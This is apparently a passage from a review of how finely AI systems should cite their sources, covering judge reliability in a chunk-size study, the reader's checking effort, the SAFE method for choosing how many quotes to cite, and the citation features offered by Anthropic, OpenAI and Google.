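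The automated judge seems fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues labelled 200 statements without being told the chunk size, and their F1 scores matched the judge's exactly for 81% of the statements. The match rate was 80% to 83% for small, medium and large chunks. A second model rescored 35,926 statements, and its F1 scores correlated at 0.88 with the first judge's, again with little difference between chunk sizes. However, the people and both models used the same definition of precision, so their agreement doesn't resolve the objection to that definition.

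The models wrote their answers and citations together, so changing the chunk size also changed the answers, and the experiment can't separate worse reasoning from worse citation. It also doesn't show whether a model used the text it cited or added the citation afterwards. Finding that out would take a deletion test such as ContextCite.

### How much a reader has to check

The main argument for citing individual sentences is that people can check them faster. Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2025), in *Think Before You Attribute*, point out that popular chat interfaces often cite whole documents, so a user has to read the full text to verify a claim. *Ground Every Sentence* argues that even citations of passages or paragraphs are too coarse and proposes a method that alternates between writing a reference and writing the claim it supports.

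In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues extend sentence-level attribution to incorrect claims, which ordinary definitions leave without a source. They argue that this makes errors easier to find and fix.

While labelling their 200 statements, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond the cited text when chunks had one or two sentences. When chunks had 16 or more sentences, most of the work was finding the relevant part. They report this only as an impression, since they did not measure how long checking takes, and they consider the trade-off an open question. They propose measuring how often people check a claim successfully and how long each claim takes.

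By a rough estimate, narrowing a citation from a document to a paragraph saves the reader much more reading than narrowing it further to a sentence. If a sentence has 20 words, an eight-sentence paragraph has 160, or about 3.5% of a 4,600-word document. Citing one sentence saves another 140 words, but only if the reader doesn't need the surrounding text to understand it, for example to find out who "he" refers to. An interface could avoid this choice by highlighting one sentence and showing the paragraph around it.

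It may also help to tell the reader how the source supports the claim. *GenProve* (2026) trains models to cite sentences and label each link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. A reader can check a quotation by comparing the words, but has to follow the reasoning to check an inference, such as Harrison's age.

### Varying the number of sources

A system can decide how much evidence each claim needs instead of using a fixed amount. Batista and colleagues' system, SAFE, predicts whether each sentence of an answer needs no source, one quote or several. It bases this prediction on 24 features of the sentence, such as its length, readability and number of named entities. SAFE then compares the sentence's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, with those of the available quotes. If the sentence needs one quote, SAFE picks the closest. If it needs several, SAFE also compares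 the sentence with pairs of quotes, averaging the two embeddings in each pair.

Batista and colleagues tested SAFE on two sets of answers with existing citations, and on a version of the smaller set, HAGRID, that they had corrected by hand. On the corrected version, it predicted the right category for 95.7% of sentences, while always guessing "one quote" would have been right for 84%. On the original HAGRID and the larger set, accuracy was 70.6% and 63.9%, almost exactly what that guess would achieve. They attribute these low figures to noisy labels, since some simple sentences had four citations and some complex ones had none. The method's success therefore depends heavily on their corrections.

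On the corrected set, the prediction step raised the share of correctly attributed sentences from 70.9% to 74.9% when SAFE could choose only one quote per sentence. When SAFE could also choose pairs of quotes, the share rose from 38.5% to 76.1%, mostly because the prediction step stopped SAFE from choosing pairs for sentences that needed only one quote.

SAFE varies the number of quotes but not their length. The quotes come with the dataset, and the longest is 5,862 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. The method also can't detect when no quote supports a claim. When it traced a summary of a scientific paper, it linked invented statements to seemingly random parts of the paper.

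### What commercial citation features return

As of November 2026, the major developers' citation features return source passages of very different sizes. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Citations* feature splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude models can cite one sentence or several consecutive sentences. The response includes the cited text and its location, using character positions for plain text and page numbers for PDFs. Developers who want passages of a different size can supply their own blocks of text, which the feature does not split.

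OpenAI advises developers who build their own citation systems to cite documents, blocks or ranges of lines. Its guide recommends blocks, such as paragraphs, for most systems, because line ranges are harder for the model to cite and whole documents are less useful to the reader. This recommendation agrees with Wang and colleagues' results, although the guide gives no measurements.

OpenAI's built-in citations identify a whole page or file rather than a passage within it. A web search citation gives the page's address and title and marks the part of the answer that the page supports. A file citation gives the file's name and the place in the answer where the citation belongs.

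Google's search feature similarly links a marked stretch of the answer to a web address. For uploaded files, Google offers File Search, which splits documents into chunks, retrieves those closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model. Developers can set the maximum chunk size, and the documentation's example uses 200 tokens, or about eight sentences. TechWyse's *Google Expands Gemini API File Search With Multimodal Retrieval* reports that the citation users receive identifies the document and page, so it can cover more text than a 200-token chunk.
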